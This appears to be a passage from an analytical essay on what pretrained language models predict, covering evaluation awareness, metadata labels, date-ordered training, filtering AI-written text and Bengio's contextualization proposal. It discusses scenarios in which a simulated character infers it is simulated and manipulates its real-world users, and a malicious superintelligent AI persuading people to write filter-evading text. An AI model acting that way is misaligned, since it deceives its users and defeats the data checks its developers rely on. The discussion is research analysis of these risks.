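Models can also infer that a prompt is an evaluation, but this isn't evidence of anthropic capture, even if a model recognises every test it takes. Exams, benchmark questions and invented scenarios are documents that people write, and many of them are on the web. A model that infers it is reading one has identified an ordinary source, as it would identify a forum post by an engineer. This can happen on any of the four readings, and it makes test results harder to interpret, but it doesn't require any doubt about whether the web, the crawler or the laws of physics are real.

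### Characters who suspect a simulation

A character in the text can also come to believe that the world is simulated. Some real people believe this, so a good predictor should sometimes write characters who do. The belief is the character's, like the authors' beliefs in Andreas's invented encyclopedia, and it need not change the predictor's own estimate of where its data came from.

Hubinger and colleagues see a problem only if the simulated characters get evidence that real people wouldn't have. They imagine a company that makes its decisions by having a model continue an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. The questions might make it obvious to the simulated Gates that somebody is using his answers to run a company. He might then conclude that the interview is a simulation and start answering to influence the people outside it, instead of giving the advice the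 company wanted. A very improbable premise could have the same effect even if the described world is consistent, because the people in it would also notice how improbable their situation is.

A model might avoid this by writing characters who never notice anything wrong. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that it would, because characters who overlook obvious inconsistencies are not accurate predictions of real people. A simpler remedy is to give the model a plausible premise, though plausibility is harder to ensure when developers set the premise indirectly through post-training instead of writing it into the prompt.

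## Changing the training data to settle what is predicted

The loss can't distinguish between readings of what a model predicts if they agree on all the training text. But developers choose that text, so they can add documents on which the readings disagree, or leave out documents that teach a model something unwanted. Proposals include labelling each document with its source and date, training in date order, removing text written by AI, and marking claims differently from facts.

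### Labels for source and date

A label at the top of a document gives the model the latent source it would otherwise have to infer. On the bridge forum, where engineers write 10% of the posts, a model without labels starts by giving "deflection" a probability of 0.04. With the label "engineer", it can start at 0.20.

Knowing the author lowers a perfect predictor's loss by at most 0.33 nats per post on average, however long the post is, because that is the entropy of the author's identity (−0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9). For knowing which of 10,000 equally common websites a document came from, the limit is 9.2 nats per document.

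In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's website name before its text for the first 90% of training, then used plain text so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The labelled model's loss on plain text was no lower, so its higher score didn't come from matching the training distribution more closely.

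Labels also steered the finished model. On a common-sense test, the name of a trivia site raised its score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the name of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Names of websites that don't exist also steered the model.

A made-up name containing "fact" and "quiz" might work only because those words often come before quiz questions, so its success doesn't show that the model works out what an imaginary website would publish, which it should do on the collection reading. When Gao and colleagues replaced every website's name with a random string during training, the average score was still 56.7%, so grouping pages by source was enough to produce the benefit.

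Other researchers have had mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that full web addresses sped up training but labels for quality and topic didn't. They saw higher test scores only when the prompt included five solved examples, and they couldn't reproduce the gain from the two-phase method. In a follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that quality and topic labels do help if they are detailed enough. They also suspect that models copy from full addresses, which often end in a summary of the page. Some of the fall in loss would then come from seeing that summary early rather than from information about the source.

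Labels can also make a model worse at inferring the source. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial text with 32 possible grammars, and for some models they labelled half the documents with the grammar. After a five-token prompt, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical string 81% of the time, and a model trained with full labels never did. After 25 tokens, both scored 82–83%. Presumably a model that can read the grammar from a label gets less practice at inferring it from the text. The two models had about the same average loss on unlabelled text, so average loss did not reveal the difference.

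Even a model that uses labels perfectly can't identify a text's source with certainty, because a label is one more observation. Hubinger and colleagues point out that someone could have faked the label or made a mistake. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a real case in which misdated scans of print documents leak later information into models that should contain only information from earlier years.

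Suppose one in 1,000 documents labelled as coming from an engineering journal really comes from a joke site. If a prompt carries the journal's label but its text is 10,000 times as likely to appear on the joke site as in the journal, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the label is wrong. A label dated 2050 is even weaker evidence of a text's origin, since any such label in today's training text would be an error.

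Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to using only genuine labels in training. They think false labels in prompts should still be safe if the model predicts what its training collection would record. False labels might not be safe on the matching-stream reading, because the model would also consider data streams in which people attach false labels to prompts.

They also suggest placing the labels at random points in the text. Developers could then start a label anywhere in a document and read the model's estimate of the document's date or source. This requires training the model to predict labels, which Gao and colleagues avoided because it slightly lowered test scores. But in the follow-up study, Fan and colleagues found that some models learned faster when they were trained to predict a label at the end of each document.

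Labelling documents by source is meant to favour the collection reading, and the coin example can test whether it does. Suppose documents labelled "newspaper" report every head and three in seven tails, while those labelled "laboratory" report every toss. In 2025 someone replaces the fair coin with one that lands heads 20% of the time, but the training text for that year includes only laboratory documents. An experimenter then asks the model for a newspaper report from 2025. The model should give heads a probability of 0.37 under the collection reading and 0.20 under the world reading. If it has only learned what usually follows the newspaper label, it should stay near 0.70, the share of heads in earlier newspaper reports. The matching-stream reading also gives 0.37, so telling it apart from the collection reading would take a further test with false labels.

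### Training in date order

Developers normally shuffle training text, so a model may train on text about 2023 before it predicts a page from 2019. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training in date order instead. The model would then always be predicting text written later than anything it had already trained on, so a request about next month would resemble its training task. They hope the model would learn to predict the output of a collection process that continues into the future rather than one that stops at the training cutoff.

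*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) compared training on shuffled records with training in date order, using invented biographies of 25,000 people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on shuffled records could answer questions about any year. Those trained in date order were accurate about the most recent period but quickly lost accuracy on earlier ones. They also needed 27–58% fewer training steps to learn a new fact.

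The date-ordered models made little use of the year in a question, even when every record included one. Zhao and Zhu explain this by calculating how much the year can lower the loss. This amount is the mutual information between the year and the answer, which measures how much knowing the year reduces uncertainty about the answer once the person is known. If someone worked for one company until 2012 and for another since, with equal numbers of records for each, knowing the year lowers the loss on the employer's name by up to 0.69 nats in shuffled text. In date order, it lowers the loss by almost nothing, because nearly all nearby records list the same employer.

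Putting the training data in date order was supposed to teach a model to look ahead, but the easiest way to predict the next record is usually to assume that nothing has changed. Hubinger and colleagues noticed a related difficulty. If the text has no gaps, every training example requires predicting only a short way ahead, and if it has large gaps, few examples require predicting across them. They hope that a model that reliably predicts a minute ahead will be a good starting point for longer forecasts.

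The experiment only partly tests their idea. The models had at most 682 million parameters, and they went through the records five times, so only the first pass consisted entirely of predictions about later text. Ordinary models show some sign of the same pull towards recent data. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the date implied by a model's verb tenses shifts when the mix of training text changes between stages of pretraining.

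Other recent work controls which years of text a model can draw on. The ChronoGPT-Instruct models, from *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, have successive training cutoffs. *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate sub-models on different periods and switches off any whose period is later than the question's date. Both methods help keep later knowledge out of a model's answers, but a clean cutoff doesn't show that a model can predict what comes after it.

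Comparing losses on next month's news wouldn't show this either, since a model specialised in the latest period would do well without any foresight. A better test would measure predictions of things that change on a known schedule. If asked for a page dated five years after the cutoff, a model that extends its collection process into the future should make people five years older and refer to elections due by then, while a model that has learned only the latest slice of the corpus should keep people the same age as at the cutoff.

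### Removing text written by AI

Hubinger and colleagues consider removing all AI-written text from the training data to stop a model from inferring that an AI wrote its prompt. They would keep what people write about AI, so the model would still learn that AI systems exist. They hope it would learn a collection process that doesn't record AI writing, and would therefore predict a human author even for a prompt that looks like an AI's work.

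They raise three difficulties. The removal has to be reliable, because a single AI document in the training text contradicts the rule that the process never records any. Suppose AI writes 24% of pages and a filter removes 99% of those. About 0.3% of the remaining pages are then by AI. If an AI is 1,000 times as likely as a person to write a particular prompt, its author is still about three times as likely to be an AI as a human. The AI pages that the filter misses will also tend to be the ones that look most human.

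Even if a filter removes all AI-written text from the training data, the model could learn different things from what remains, and nobody knows how to control which. The remaining text is consistent with a process that skips AI writing, one that collects from a web where AIs write very little, and one that keeps whatever a particular detector accepts. If the model learned the third, it might respond to a prompt that looks like an AI's work by writing AI text that the detector accepts.

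Hubinger and colleagues think the last difficulty they raise may be fatal. A malicious superintelligent AI could persuade people to write what it wanted, and their text would pass any filter that checks whether a human wrote it. A milder version of this happens without superintelligence when someone asks a chatbot a question and repeats the answer in their own words, since a human wrote the text but the content came from an AI.

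An alternative is to train only on text from before AI writing became common. This makes AI-written text much easier to remove, but the model loses the recent data. Adding the later text and asking only about the past doesn't solve the problem, because the training data then includes what really happened. The model could treat a prompt about a nuclear war in 2020 as fiction.

Removing AI text from the training data is an attempt to make the model predict what a particular collection process would produce, in this case one that leaves out AI text. An experimenter could test whether models learn such omissions by using a forum where some accounts are openly bots. The training text would leave out every post by those accounts but keep people's replies to them. The experimenter would then describe a new bot on a different forum and have the model continue a thread where the bot is due to post.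 A model that has learned the omission should skip to the next human reply, while one that predicts the forum itself should write the bot's post. The experimenter would record how often each happens, especially when the prompt gives strong evidence that the bot has posted.

### Marking claims and facts differently

The Scientist AI proposal from Bengio and colleagues depends on rewriting the training data, a step they call contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven theorems appear as facts. Everything else appears as a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, "Hello!" becomes the fact that somebody said hello.

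Suppose people disagree about whether rusty bolts caused the collapse of the footbridge that came down in a storm. If an engineer writes in a newspaper that they did, the training data includes the record "this engineer claimed that rusty bolts caused the collapse", with the date and the newspaper's name. The data doesn't record the claim itself as true, because nobody has measured or proved it.

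The predictor still has to assign a probability to "x is true". During training, a second model called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for each record. When the record is a claim that x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among them. This makes the truth of x a latent variable, something the predictor never observes but uses to explain what it does observe. If x starts with a probability of 0.3, and the engineer would claim it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, then

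p(engineer claims x) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

The predictor's loss on the engineer's claim now depends partly on its probability for x, so training adjusts that probability as well. With invented figures for two more sources, Bayes' rule gives:

| Record | Chance of this record if x is true | Chance if x is false | Probability of x afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident who blames the council for everything claims x | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
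| The engineer claims x | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| The council denies x | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

The resident's claim changes nothing because the resident would have made it whether or not it was true. A user can also ask about x directly, rather than asking what a resident would write. Bengio and colleagues argue that this loses no expressive power, since a user could still recover next-word predictions by asking how likely each word is to come next in a given text.

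The paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. Sorting the records is also risky, because the theory assumes that everything in factual form is true. If the sorting program wrongly puts x in that form, the predictor should treat x as certain, whereas it could at least treat a false label as uncertain. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking the data for suspicious records and having the system decline to answer more often.

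### Truth or trusted opinion

The main objection is that the predictor might learn the wrong meaning for the factual form. Every record in that form comes from a source that the developers trust, so "x is true" could come to mean that x is true, that a trusted source would assert x, or that the sorting program would file x under facts. All three fit the factual records equally well. In the vault example, the predictor might predict what a reliable guard would report instead of whether the diamond is there.

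Bengio and colleagues reply that the claims in the data help determine what a variable means. People's beliefs usually have causes in the world, so one fact can explain what many authors say in different languages and years. Facts also have to be consistent with each other, unlike people's claims. A variable with some other meaning would need a longer description and would explain the data less well. They present this as an assumption to test, and say that their design only partly solves the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

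This is a good reply to the worry that the variable could mean something arbitrary. It is weaker against the possibility that the variable means "a trusted source would assert x", which also has a short description and explains many claims. That meaning differs from "x is true" when trusted sources are wrong. If every inspector had called the footbridge sound, their opinion wouldn't explain why it fell, but rusty bolts would. Training data with many such cases should favour truth. On questions where no measurement has ever contradicted the experts, the data do much less to distinguish the two meanings.

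In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same programme, Bengio accepts that the meaning of these variables might drift and suggests checking them against a normal language model's output. That would catch strange meanings, but it's a poor check for this error because a normal language model learned its usage from what people assert.

Bengio also argues that, with enough data and computation, the predictor can be trusted when it is confident, and that the worst it can do is not report something it has inferred. This guarantee covers statements that follow from the data with certainty, including statements about how probable something is given the data. The cause of a bridge collapse rarely follows with certainty, so the guarantee would cover a statement of how probable a particular cause is given the evidence, but not the statement that it was the cause.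 The guarantee also assumes that the predictor interprets the question as intended.

Of these changes to the data, only contextualization is meant to make the model predict the world. Bengio and colleagues propose testing it with pairs of questions that differ only in form, and with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Those tests would show whether the predictor distinguishes the two forms and uses them consistently, but a model that predicts trusted opinion could also pass many of them.

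A harder test would use questions on which experts agreed but a later measurement proved them wrong. The developers would remove that measurement and everything written after it from the training data, but keep the raw evidence that pointed to the right answer. They would then ask the predictor for the probability that x is true and the probability that a leading expert would claim x. If the two answers match, the first probably reflects expert opinion. If the first is consistently closer to the withheld measurements, the predictor is using the evidence to go beyond what its trusted sources would say.
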